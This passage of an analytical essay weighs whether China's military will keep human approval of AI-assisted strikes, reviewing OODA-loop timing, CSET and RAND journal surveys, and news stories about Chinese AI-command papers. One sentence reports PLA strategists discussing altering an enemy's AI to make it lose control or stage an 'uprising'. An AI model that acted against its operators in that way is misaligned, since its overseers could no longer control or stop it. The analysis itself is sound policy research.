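The table leaves out acting, the last step of the OODA loop. Suppose the launchers need ten more minutes to move into position and fire, and AI can't shorten that time. The full cycle then falls from 30 minutes to 14, and approval's share of it rises only from about 7 percent to about 14 percent. The argument is strongest where action is almost immediate, as in missile defense or cyber operations, and weaker where an army has to move heavy equipment.

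The approval time may not stay at two minutes either. It can shrink, as in the drone-defense trial, where the commander chose a plan within four seconds. It can also grow. Kania warns in her 2025 paper that language models' mistakes are hard to detect without careful validation. An officer who took this seriously might need four minutes instead of two, which would make the cycle six minutes long and approval two-thirds of it. He would delay the cycle more than before, but he would also catch errors that did not exist when his staff wrote the plans.

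AI may not shorten the other steps as much as the table assumes. According to Kania's 2017 report, PLA researchers had written that suitable training data were hard to get. Data on a likely opponent are even harder to collect. Some authors in CNA's sample worried that corrupted data and disguises would fool autonomous weapons. Software has improved since, but an enemy still has good reason to hide its forces and deceive sensors.

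There is also a problem with how analysts read the word "bottleneck". When the Chinese writers Dahm cites say that decision-making holds up the loop, they could mean either working out options, which took 13 of the original 20 minutes in the table, or approval, which took 2. A PLA officer who complains about slow decisions may want help working out options, and decision support can provide that without changing the approval step.

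Dong Jianmin, whose articles both CNA and Iida use, proposes, in Iida's account, a support system that analyzes the latest situation and prompts the commander to decide. Dong argues that people can't absorb information that changes from moment to moment, so decisions by commanders alone would come too late. This reasoning resembles the argument for the singularity, though his system still has the commander decide.

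### What else a commander could do

Dropping approval helps only if the minutes saved change the outcome, even where approval takes up half the cycle. A side with a four-minute cycle, including two minutes for approval, is already well ahead of an enemy who needs ten minutes. If the enemy needs only three, those two minutes could lose the engagement.

A commander in the second position could also give approval in advance. Dahm disputes the common belief that PLA units would be helpless without contact with headquarters. In his account, the PLA thinks it can build command into the design of its systems and into plans made before the fighting starts. For the air-defense brigade at the port, this might mean a standing order to fire on anything that crosses a certain line at a certain speed. The commander would have made a real decision, possibly after days of thought. But he would be out of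 the loop once the attack began, so someone who looked only at the battle would see a machine acting alone.

A Chinese commander could also gain the advantage by slowing the enemy down. Dahm argues that the PLA wants AI mainly to paralyze an opponent's information networks, whereas American thinking puts more weight on firepower and maneuver. If jamming and cyberattacks stretched the enemy's decision cycle from three minutes to twelve, the Chinese commander could keep his two minutes for approval and still finish first. Chinese enthusiasm for winning the OODA race is therefore compatible with a good deal of human control on the Chinese side.

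Dropping human approval has its own dangers. Kania reported in 2017 that PLA strategists had discussed making an enemy lose control of its AI, or even altering it to cause an "uprising". An army that hopes to do this to others has a reason to keep someone who can stop its own machines.

The claim that AI favors first strikes needs similar care. One of CNA's authors imagines weapons that hide near their targets until the right moment. CNA found no discussion of how such strikes might escalate a war, which is worrying. But the side that strikes first picks the moment, so it has plenty of time for a human decision, while the defender has only minutes or seconds. A belief in first strikes therefore gives an army more reason to automate its defenses than the order to attack.

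### Above the tactical level

The same arithmetic applies at any scale. If a theater headquarters needed 5 hours for sensing, 13 for options and 2 for approval, and AI cut sensing and options to 1 hour each, approval would again take up half the total time. But the pressure to drop approval depends on whether the enemy can do something decisive within those two hours.

Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science discussed how to divide command between people and AI in PLA Daily in April 2019. In Iida's summary, they would give AI systems command authority in tactical tasks such as air, missile and network defense, because human reactions are too slow. People would still command directly when an action was politically sensitive, had a special objective or took place in a complex environment. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the authority to plan operations,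 assign duties, select targets and allocate resources. At the strategic level, people would decide when to start and stop fighting and would control weapons that can cause mass casualties, however much AI improved.

Although this is only a newspaper article, it is better evidence for the autonomy reading than the singularity passage is. Its authors work at the PLA's leading institute for military theory, name particular tasks, and give slow human reactions as the reason. An army that required an officer's approval for every shot would be less likely to print such an article, so for tactical air defense the likelihood ratio is above 1. For decisions about going to war it is below 1, because the authors leave those decisions to people even if the technology advances quickly.

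The campaign level is the hardest to judge. Yuan and co-authors argue that handing over authority there would speed up decisions and make better use of resources. The second reason would apply even without time pressure. They say only that the transfer could be partial, which leaves open who would approve a list of targets.

Two authors in CNA's sample suggest one way to divide the work between people and weapons. People would choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, and weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. People would still make decisions, but one level higher. At the port, an officer would approve the defense of a sector against a certain kind of attack, and the batteries would handle each drone.

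### Any army

None of the three premises is specific to China. The OODA loop comes from an American colonel, John Boyd. In the mid-2000s the US defense research agency DARPA ran Deep Green, a program meant to generate options for commanders, predict the results and keep the enemy "inside our decision cycle". Kania reports that PLA researchers studied it closely. In *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*, an article in a Peking University journal, Qi (2021) likewise writes that the Chinese and US militaries both expect AI to make command and control more effective and efficient.

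American officials said they would resist the pressure. Ashton Carter, then defense secretary, said that the United States would never pursue "true autonomy". Kania doubted that the commitment to keep people in charge could survive the trend in technology. She also asked whether an officer is really in the loop when machine learning has processed most of the intelligence he receives. That question is as difficult for the Pentagon as for the PLA. Because an American officer might make the same case for speed, a Chinese article that praises it is close to neutral evidence.

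An analyst who predicts that the PLA in particular will drop approval needs a further premise about China. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, offered one when he predicted that authoritarian governments would drift toward full automation because they see people as the weak point in the machine. Kania suggested another in 2017, that the PLA might face fewer or different legal and ethical limits, although she allowed that its writers might not have discussed them much yet.

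Chinese writers have since discussed ethical questions, which CNA found in 11 of its 52 articles, including the killing of civilians and who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. One author, Chen Cong, proposed in 2018 to assign blame by the type of system. The commander is responsible when AI only advises, and the developer is liable when air defense has to react too quickly for people to take part in the decision. Chen thus assumes that some weapons will fire without human approval, as American naval defenses already can, and treats this as a legal problem to solve.

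## Surveys of Chinese journal articles by CSET and RAND

CNA took Chen Cong's proposal, like the rest of its sample, from official news outlets. Chinese engineers and academics write in more technical detail in journals. Three reviews have examined large numbers of journal articles, two from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and one from RAND. The CSET researchers found Chinese authors worried that AI could start a war or make one worse. The RAND researchers found little discussion of that danger, which seems to contradict CSET's finding.

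### How the researchers chose their articles

Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), from CSET, covers 58 articles that PLA officers, defense-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities wrote between 2016 and 2020. Fedasiuk turned to journals because official plans are a poor guide to what engineers are developing, and because skeptics can dismiss leaders' public statements as "cheap talk". He assessed the articles' arguments about how AI affects military capabilities and strategic stability (roughly, a situation in which neither of two nuclear powers sees an advantage in striking first).

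*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), also written for CSET, reviewed articles from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for seven pairs of terms. Six paired deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability with artificial intelligence or machine learning, and the seventh paired "weapon" with artificial intelligence. He discarded irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI.

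His appendix has a small error that could matter to anyone repeating the search. The Chinese column repeats the word for deterrence where the English column lists "nuclear weapons". If he used the Chinese terms as printed, he searched for fewer combinations than he lists. The effect is probably slight, because the Chinese term for nuclear weapons contains the word for weapon, which he also searched for.

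For each of the 59 articles, Bresnick logged the authors' concerns, the difficulties they expected and the remedies they proposed. Because open criticism of the PLA can harm an author's career, he also treated recommendations as signs that the author saw weaknesses in the PLA. He may therefore read an engineer's call for better sensors as a view that the PLA's sensors are poor. This inference is often fair, but engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field.

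He read 130 articles and picked the 59 that discuss obstacles, so his sample shows what troubles Chinese authors but not how common such doubts are. The other 71 articles had no such discussion.

Wang and colleagues at RAND started from journals instead of search terms. They looked for journals in which several PLA-affiliated authors had published on AI, adding more until they had 16. Some belong to PLA universities, while others, such as *Computer Engineering and Applications*, are general technical journals. They also reviewed everything from the faculty of one college at the National University of Defense Technology, and searched PLA Daily, China Central Television and other media by keyword.

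Wang and colleagues say they reviewed more than 100 publications from January 2024 to July 2025. In one place they describe these as journal articles alone, and in another they include news and commentary. They sorted the material by theme but give no coding rules and no count for each theme. They consider the journals representative partly because the research in them matches the PLA's stated aim of AI-enabled kill chains. This is somewhat circular, since the review is supposed to find out what PLA researchers work on.

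| | CSET 2020 | CSET 2024 | RAND 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016 to 2020 | 2020 to 2022 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Size | 58 articles | 130 articles, 59 of them in detail | More than 100 items |
| Selection | Journal articles on AI and future weapons | Seven keyword pairs, six of them about deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability | 16 journals, one college's publications and official media |
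| Authors | Officers, defense engineers, academics | Of the 59: 20 by PLA authors, 16 from defense industry, 12 from civilian universities, 11 other or unknown | No breakdown |
| Main subject | Effects on capabilities and strategic stability | Obstacles to military AI | Kill chains, logistics and weaknesses |

None of the reviews reports how many authors want an officer to approve each strike and how many would leave the decision to a machine, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the dispute.

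### Misgivings in the CSET reviews

The articles in Fedasiuk's sample predict that AI will make it easier to find, target and strike an enemy, mainly through smarter munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also predict that it will undermine strategic stability, most often arguing that it could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

Much of this fear concerned American AI. Chinese authors worried that a US anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits security flaws, and programs for decision support and training could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack. CSET concluded that they tended to overestimate US capabilities, and compared their concern to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap". But even if an army is wrong to fear that it will have little time to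 respond, the fear gives it a reason to want faster software, whoever makes the final decision.

Most of the experts in Bresnick's report still thought the United States was ahead. One article from a Tsinghua University laboratory called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Others complained about the PLA's data, sensors, technical standards and testing. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said some military data existed only on paper. China also had not fought a war in more than four decades, so engineers had little combat data to train AI on.

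The complaints about communications matter most for human control, because an officer can't approve a shot by a vehicle he can't reach. Authors wrote that jamming could cut the link between a drone and its ground station, and that long-range links to underwater vehicles were difficult or impossible to maintain. Some wanted more autonomous vehicles for this reason, while others wanted research on better networks. The argument for autonomy is therefore based on unreliable communications as well as the need for speed.

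Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick reviewed also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war. They feared that systems people could not explain, predict or control might start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. They added that soldiers who distrusted such a system might use it badly or refuse to use it. Bresnick says these misgivings contradict "some U.S. discussions of China's views of military AI", citing in a note the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US advisory body. He also contrasts the authors' sense that China is behind with American warnings that it has taken the lead.

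Bresnick's evidence refutes the claim that Chinese experts don't care whether military AI is safe. It is much weaker evidence against the autonomy reading. An army that planned to let weapons choose their own targets would need reliable software even more than one whose officers checked every shot, so its engineers would have at least as much reason to complain about flaws. Most of the remedies in the report are technical, such as better data, common standards and more testing. If they worked, much of the experts' objection would disappear. Bresnick also finds that the experts appear to favor developing these weapons despite the risks.

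The misgivings also come from a narrower range of sources than it seems. Bresnick's table of concerns about trust has twenty entries. Five cite the same article, by Zeng Zilin, about the US Army's use of AI, and four others cite an article by Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons. People who write about arms control are more likely than most engineers to focus on what could go wrong.

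Bresnick cautions that authors outside the PLA may know little about its secret work, and those inside it may not be free to discuss what they know. He does not claim that any of them influences policy. Censorship may also have removed some criticism, so the published doubts may understate the private ones. He thinks deliberate deception is unlikely because the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists.

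### The kill chain, step by step

Wang and colleagues found research on nearly everything the air-defense brigade at the port would have to do. Work on detecting small targets, recognizing radar jamming and determining how an enemy radar is operating could help the brigade find the attackers. Studies on identifying types of aircraft group or recognizing flight patterns could help classify them. Other researchers clean up underwater images, which might help the PLA identify threats below the surface.

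At the tracking step, Chinese researchers use deep learning to follow moving targets. They also work on tracking ships and on drones that follow targets autonomously. The targeting research is narrower than the name suggests, covering missile paths, guidance in the last phase of flight, and the limits set by a missile's approach angle and field of view. Homing missiles have steered themselves toward their targets for decades, so better guidance doesn't show who orders the launch.

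RAND's only example of research on predicting intent, the Air Force Engineering University study, dates from 2022, before the review period begins. The review therefore doesn't show how much work Chinese researchers did on intent in 2024 and 2025.

Decision support is the step that matters most to the dispute. Wang and colleagues cite eight publications on it, covering scheduling, fire planning, force deployment, missions across several domains, air combat command, control of unmanned systems, countering jamming, and "autonomous decisionmaking". The one on force deployment is a commentary in PLA Daily, not a technical paper. Wang and colleagues describe the group as research on how information can "accelerate or automate" decisions. Automating a decision, unlike accelerating it, may take it away from the officer, and the short descriptions don't show which of the two most of the engineers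 had in mind.

RAND's list has no heading for authorizing a strike, so a reader can't tell from it whether an officer has to approve one. It also has no heading for checking the result, although elsewhere Wang and colleagues mention a method that assigns ground-attack drones according to damage assessments.

Of the research surveyed, the work on swarms comes closest to machines that act on their own. Chinese engineers study how drones can plan routes, keep formation and divide tasks among themselves, and apply these methods to area defense, air combat, search, and strikes on several targets at once. Wang and colleagues infer that the PLA expects swarms to fight other swarms, which would require complex coordination "without continuous human oversight". They also cite a commentary in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology predict that groups of unmanned systems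 will become the "main actors" in war.

These papers somewhat support the autonomy reading, but only at the level of the swarm. Any army that wants swarms has to let the drones coordinate, and an officer might still choose the target area and approve the attack before launch. The evidence would be stronger if the papers had described drones that pick new targets after launch without human approval.

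Other researchers in RAND's sample study how software should present options to its users. Some propose adapting the recommendations to the user's field or the current step of the OODA loop, and others to the degree of uncertainty. Like the drone-defense screen, this work slightly favors the human-command reading, but an officer may not have time to read even a well-designed list of options.

### From concepts to use

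Despite all this research, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or make machines cooperate, with no evidence of concrete applications and no published results. They write that it is too early to determine whether the research will achieve the effects the PLA wants. The PLA Daily article about "autonomously" closing the kill chain therefore described an aim.

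"Only conceptual" is too strong a description of Chinese work up to early 2026, partly because of evidence in the same RAND paper. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 program on Chinese state television about swarm tests at the National University of Defense Technology, in which a single operator could reportedly control more than 200 drones. They also mention footage of the GJ-11, an unmanned aircraft, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The television program aired after their review period, and tests don't show regular use by combat units, but these are physical trials of cooperating machines.

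The drone-defense exercises in which a commander chose a plan within four seconds are another exception. The paper on them was published in 2024, within the period RAND surveyed, but it is in English, and Wang and colleagues don't cite it. It names no PLA unit as the user, so it doesn't contradict a finding about PLA publications, but it shows that Chinese researchers had tested a faster decision cycle with real sensors and weapons.

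Secrecy could explain much of the lack of published examples of automated fire control in PLA service. Local units of the PLA's army, navy and air force have openly reported using AI to manage warehouses, and Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as military logistics. If the PLA had put automated fire control into service, it would probably not publicize it in the same way. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, and even weaker evidence about whether the PLA wants a human or a machine to make the decision, because it could keep either kind of system secret.

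The logistics articles also complicate the argument from speed. The Chinese writers in Dahm's article described decision-making as the bottleneck in the OODA loop. Tang Xueqin and two colleagues, from the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, consider the speed of supply a critical bottleneck for rapid strikes over a large area. Authors tend to find the bottleneck in their own specialty, but supply does set a limit, because a brigade that has run out of missiles gains nothing by approving the next shot sooner.

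Wang and colleagues give a technical reason to expect people to stay involved, at least for a time. They consider AI well suited to spotting and classifying targets, and to firing decisions where the situation is clear. But they argue that for more complicated tactical decisions it lacks a robust "world model", an internal picture of how physical events, causes and risks are related. They therefore judge it too brittle for full tactical autonomy, and warn that the PLA would create a weakness its enemies could exploit if it relied on such systems to approve and carry out attacks.

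That judgment describes AI as of late 2025. AI models can now carry out much longer software tasks on their own than they could then, though such tasks don't test judgment in combat. The human-command reading is stronger where it relies on responsibility or Party authority, because better programs don't remove either.

RAND's comparison with other armed forces also limits what analysts can conclude from the journals. Wang and colleagues write that the PLA's priorities in AI "do not differ markedly" from those of other countries. They add that the PLA may have more motivation and confidence because it sees AI as a rare chance to leap ahead of the United States and because China believes it has an advantage in building humanoid robots. Neither belief would specifically lead an army to drop human approval, though an army in a hurry might take more risks.

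Some of the resemblance is deliberate. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, an analysis of 140 Chinese academic articles, shows how closely Chinese scholars follow American programs. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and it is named more often than all other countries combined. Many of the scholars treat American projects as a model as well as a threat. A Chinese paper on swarms or faster targeting may therefore be mainly evidence that its author has studied the Pentagon's plans.

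### Why CSET and RAND differ on escalation

Both CSET reviews found that Chinese experts feared escalation. Bresnick reports that most of the scholars he cites thought emerging technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging preemptive strikes and arms races and by making conflicts harder to contain. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* quotes his later statement that many of them feared "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war.

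Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability or AI that escapes human control. They also found no articles focused on making AI politically reliable. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to experts outside the military.

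The surveys may differ because PLA authors stopped worrying, or stopped saying so in public, between 2022, when the CSET samples end, and 2024, when RAND's begins. Some later evidence suggests otherwise. RAND quotes a 2024 piece in which Shi Haiming and two co-authors from the National University of Defense Technology warn that autonomous weapons will make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad. This is a worry about war, although they attach it to the United States. A Jamestown Foundation analysis from after November 2024 describes Chinese experts who see both risks and rewards in adding AI to nuclear command systems. These examples show that Chinese experts were still discussing the risks, but not whether such discussion had become less common.

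Differences in who wrote the articles might also explain the result. Civilian academics wrote 12 of Bresnick's 59 articles, and specialists in international relations have more reason than missile engineers to discuss how wars spread. But some of the warnings come from inside the PLA. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes PLA-affiliated experts who write that handing battlefield decisions to autonomous weapons "may lead to escalation of conflicts", and others who warn of "infinite escalation" in a crisis. Lawfare cautions that none of these articles is authoritative PLA guidance.

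The journals and search terms explain more of the difference between the two surveys. Six of Bresnick's seven keyword pairs included deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. An author who mentions strategic stability in an abstract will usually discuss what might upset it. Many of the articles Bresnick cites on escalation come from policy journals such as *Foreign Affairs Review*, *Global Review* and *International Forum*, while RAND's list consists mostly of technical journals such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. The seven journals that appear most often in Bresnick's sample supplied 24 of his 59 articles, and none of the seven is on RAND's list.

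A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Chinese authors publish 1,000 articles on military AI, 100 in policy journals and 900 in engineering journals. Half of the policy articles discuss escalation, but only 1 percent of the engineering articles do. One researcher reads 40 policy articles and 20 engineering articles and finds about 20 that discuss escalation, a third of the sample. Another reads 100 engineering articles and finds one. Both describe their samples correctly, but the share in the whole literature is 59 in 1,000, or about 6 percent.

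*The US Factor* provides a partial test of this explanation. It uses the same database as Bresnick and also runs to 2022, but it starts in 1988 and includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Their authors overwhelmingly urged China to embrace AI quickly and rarely expressed caution. One exception was an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Since the database was the same and the dates overlapped, the different search terms seem to have produced this much less worried group of authors. However, the study was mainly about Chinese views of the United States and did not count references to escalation, which limits the comparison.

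The division between journals is not absolute, either. Bresnick's sample includes a 2022 article on AI in American and Russian nuclear forces from *Command Information Systems and Technology*, a journal also on RAND's list. He cites it for the concern that algorithms people can't explain would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning. Researchers could check whether such articles became rarer by applying one set of search terms to the same journals from 2016 to 2025. Until someone does, the difference in selection best explains most of the conflict between the surveys, but a real decline in concern remains possible.

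RAND's limited access to the articles may have widened the gap. Bresnick read all 130 of his articles in full. Many of the journals RAND surveyed don't offer full text online, so Wang and colleagues often had to rely on abstracts or summaries. An engineering abstract usually has room only for the problem, the method and the result, so a warning about escalation is more likely to appear in the introduction or conclusion, where a reader of abstracts would miss it.

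Abstracts may also leave the human role unclear. One on fire planning may omit that an officer approves the plan or, just as easily, that the software sends it straight to the launchers. The CETC abstracts on digital twins and target selection did not say whether a person or the software chose the action, whereas the full paper on drone defense described the commander's part second by second. RAND's catalog is therefore good evidence of what PLA researchers study but not of how much authority they would give the machine. To learn that, a reader would need the full texts, starting with the papers on fire planning, air combat command and autonomous decisions.

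## Four Chinese papers that made news

Most people who follow the news never read Chinese engineering papers, or even surveys of them, and learn about this research from stories about single papers. At least four stories about AI and military command have circulated since January 2024. Each was based on a real Chinese publication, but the headlines often misdescribed it.

Three of the papers appeared in *Command Control and Simulation*. The journal belongs to the 716th Research Institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds naval and civilian ships, according to *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a rebuttal in the China newsletter Pekingnology. The journal appears to be the bimonthly that the Oriprobe catalog lists under the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, which merged into the present company in 2019. Researchers at PLA universities,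 however, wrote all three papers, and publication in the journal does not commit the company or the PLA to their proposals.

The remaining story was about two articles in *China Military Science*. The Academy of Military Science publishes that journal, so the journal is closer to the people who write PLA doctrine.

### The virtual commander

In 2024, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported that the PLA's National Defense University had built an artificial commander and confined it to a laboratory. Stephen Chen began the article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, by stating that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. He wrote that the program had "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA and was learning fast. It copied a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including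 the flaws.

The paper behind the story is *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025). Chen dates its publication to May and calls the journal "Common Control & Simulation", a name that makes it hard to find. A library catalog dates the printed issue to February 2025, so the journal presumably put the paper online first. All three authors work at the university's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The university answers directly to the Central Military Commission, according to *PLA Daily translation: reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The college also employs Hu Xiaofeng, the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

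Jia and colleagues set out to solve a wargaming problem. A staff can test a plan for a joint operation in a simulator, where simple rules are enough to move the ships and aircraft. But somebody has to play the commander, who reacts when the plan goes wrong, and the command programs in existing simulators decide badly. Casawi's *World's first AI military commander developed and confined in a Chinese lab*, a reworded copy of the Post's story, adds that too few senior commanders are free to take part. If a staff wanted to try a plan 500 times against different enemy moves, and each run took two hours, a general would have to spend 1,000 hours on it. A program that decides roughly as the general would could do the runs instead.

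The designers would copy a commander's flaws because a simulator with a perfect commander would not reveal the weakness of a plan that works only under such a commander. Jia and colleagues base their model on what the English abstract calls "natural decision-making" theory. They probably mean naturalistic decision-making, a school of psychology that studies how experienced people decide under pressure. Its best-known finding is that these people recognize a situation as similar to one they know and take the first option that seems workable, without comparing all the others.

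In their abstract, Jia and colleagues define the virtual commander's role and describe a framework with separate models of its thinking and behavior. They call this a feasible solution but report no war games, scores or learning. Chen's account of a program that already leads all branches in endless virtual wars goes well beyond the abstract. "Supreme" is also misleading. Nobody in the simulation ranks above the virtual commander, but the abstract places it at the joint campaign level, roughly that of a theater headquarters.

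In the abstract, Jia and colleagues say they want to make "man-not-in-loop" experiments practical, a phrase that could easily mislead an analyst. In wargaming, it means that the simulation runs without a human player, but in a debate about weapons it would mean that nobody approves the shot. Someone who searched Chinese journals for "out of the loop" and counted the results would record this paper as support for autonomous warfare, although Jia and colleagues only want to run a simulator without taking up staff time.

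The program is part of a simulator and needs simulated forces to command, so the word "cage" in the headline is misleading. It suggests that the scientists had locked up something dangerous. To command real units, the program would need live intelligence, communications and officers willing to obey it, and Jia and colleagues propose none of these in their abstract. Like CETC's proposed digital twin, though, a good imitation of a commander might still be useful outside the simulator.

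Chen supports the word "forbidden" with the principle that "the Party commands the gun", which Mao Zedong stated in 1938, and the rule that only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. The principle establishes which institution controls the army, but not how much an officer under that institution may delegate to software. A theater commander who let a program assign missiles during an operation ordered by the Commission would not obviously violate the principle. Chen writes that drones and robot dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters. "Forbidden" is therefore a reasonable inference about headquarters, but he doesn't cite a ban.

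Lim quotes an argument from a 2025 PLA Daily article that AI cannot resolve how command authority is allocated. The argument is about what AI can do, and officers don't have to obey it as they would a regulation.

The claim changed again when other outlets repeated it. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* attributes the principle of Party control to the paper, but the abstract doesn't mention the Party. An analyst in the human-command camp could now cite Chinese military scientists as saying that AI may not command, although the claim comes from a journalist's background paragraph. The paper itself favors neither camp (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because an army needs to test its plans whether or not it wants machines to command.

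### Three questions for two chatbots

On Friday, January 12, 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its military AI to commercial language models for the first time. According to the original text, the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own system and two Chinese models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. The following Monday, Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell 11.5 percent, their largest drop since 2022, and the company lost HK$36 billion in market value.

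Pekingnology blames the story for the fall. The timing makes this plausible, although one day's price movement can't prove it. A physical link would have implied that Baidu was knowingly working with the PLA, and investors could expect American sanctions to follow. The Post later changed the sentence to read that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the two models. It didn't flag the change until 6:04 on Monday evening, after a full day's trading.

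*Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* is by Sun, Liao and colleagues (2024). The journal released it in December 2023 and printed it in April 2024. The record under its Chinese title, *基于大模型的态势认知智能体*, lists all four authors at the Information Engineering University of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare.

Sun and colleagues propose a program that would use the positions of forces on a battlefield to work out what is likely to happen next. It would have components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation, with a language model as its long-term memory. They call the work a preliminary idea. The Post's reporter described the proposed program as a working military AI that converted masses of sensor data into text and sent it to the chatbots. Pekingnology mainly objects that no such system existed, so there was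 nothing to link to Baidu.

Sun and colleagues did run what they call experiments, which Pekingnology translates. They consist of three prompts and three answers. In the first prompt, they gave Ernie lists of Libyan air-defense units and American aircraft, along with the targets, which included Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters. They told it to assume that the Americans would destroy the air defenses before attacking the main targets, and asked for the route of the reconnaissance flights. Ernie divided the aircraft among tasks and noted that each F-111F carries two pilots. The part of the answer that the paper reproduces contains no route.

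They then asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie suggested concentrating missile brigades around the cities, attacking the carriers, jamming, using ground troops to resist a landing, and cooperating with countries such as Russia. The Post described the scenario as the 2011 intervention in Libya. The aircraft and carriers fit the American attacks of 1986, but at that time Libya would have had to call on the Soviet Union rather than Russia.

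In the remaining test, Sun and colleagues gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked for the next moves of six allied formations. Spark's one-sentence output directed some toward Basra and the others toward Hafar al-Batin. The Post reported that the military AI had created this map, but Pekingnology found identical maps in public sources, and Sun and colleagues write that they took theirs from a classic battle.

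The Post also reported that the models had successfully predicted the next American move. But the wars are famous, so Ernie and Spark had probably read about them in training, as Yuxuan Jia points out in a critique at the end of the Pekingnology post. The prompt about Libya also already contained the two phases of the American attack, so a two-phase answer was not a prediction. Sun and colleagues didn't score any answer against what happened. They wrote that Ernie's suggestions for Libya were too general to help a commander prepare, but found Spark's answer more specific.

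Pekingnology is weaker on one point of translation. The Post's reporter wrote that the process was "completely free of human involvement", based on a sentence in which Sun and colleagues use the word *quanzidong*. Pekingnology argues that the word here means "of its own volition", but it ordinarily means "fully automatic", so the Post's reading is defensible. The Post's mistake was to apply the word to the tests, in which people chose the scenarios and wrote the questions. Sun and colleagues use it to define the method they hope to develop, in which a machine would play out a battle by itself.

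In the same introduction they write that the program would generate several possible developments "for human final decision-making". So the program would automate the forecast, and a person would still choose what to do about it. This is decision support, and it was at a very early stage.

Chinese military researchers have since used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, according to an August 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Training a system on a model's answers is a much more serious use than asking it three questions, but it doesn't make the American companies partners of the PLA.

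Kania reports that Baidu and CETC's 28th Research Institute set up a joint laboratory on command technology in 2018. This is far better evidence of Baidu's ties to the defense industry than anything in Sun's paper, and investors worried about such ties had reason for concern six years before the story appeared.

### The battalion assistant

The story with the most impressive numbers is about a language-model assistant for battalion staffs. Bo Huang and a team from the National University of Defense Technology described it in a paper published in *Command Control and Simulation* on March 12, 2026. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) is the fullest English account discussed here. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* credits its figures to the South China Morning Post.

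The assistant reads incoming battlefield reports, picks out the important ones and connects fragments from different sources. It then shows the commander the main dangers and what he still doesn't know. Huang's team tested it in a simulated amphibious landing, with troops and armor pushing inland from a beachhead while electronic jamming disrupted communications. They compared it with five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had worked on amphibious warfare research. The team reported that the response was 43 percent faster and that the assistant recalled over 90 percent of the vital information under jamming, which the experts could not match.

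It is unclear who was 43 percent faster than whom. CW Pakistan says in its headline that the machine outperformed human commanders, and The Defense Post reports that it decided faster than experienced commanders. But in the body of its article, CW Pakistan writes that the assistant allowed "the command team to act 43 percent faster than before". If that is right, the number compares people with the assistant to people without it, so it measures how much the software helps a staff and doesn't show whether the software could command alone.

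The percentage is ambiguous too. If a task used to take ten minutes, "43 percent faster" can mean that it now takes 43 percent less time (5.7 minutes) or that the team works at 1.43 times its old speed (about 7 minutes).

Even on the more generous interpretation, the gain would not make human approval the main delay. The invented staff in the argument about speed needed 20 minutes for a decision, including 2 for the commander's approval. Cutting the total by 43 percent leaves 11.4 minutes. If approval still takes 2 minutes, its share rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. That increases the pressure to drop it, but other work still takes most of the time.

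Five experts are enough to show the direction of a large effect. If all five had worked faster with the assistant, the probability of that happening by chance alone would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. But five are too few to establish that the gain is 43 percent rather than, say, 20 or 60. The experts also had a background in research on landings, so "experienced commanders" may be too strong a description.

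The figure for recall needs similar care. CW Pakistan writes that the assistant recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy. The Defense Post describes the same figure as accuracy in identifying relevant information, and by its headline it has become the accuracy with which AI outperformed commanders. If Huang's team used the standard measure from information retrieval, then

recall = vital reports found / all vital reports.

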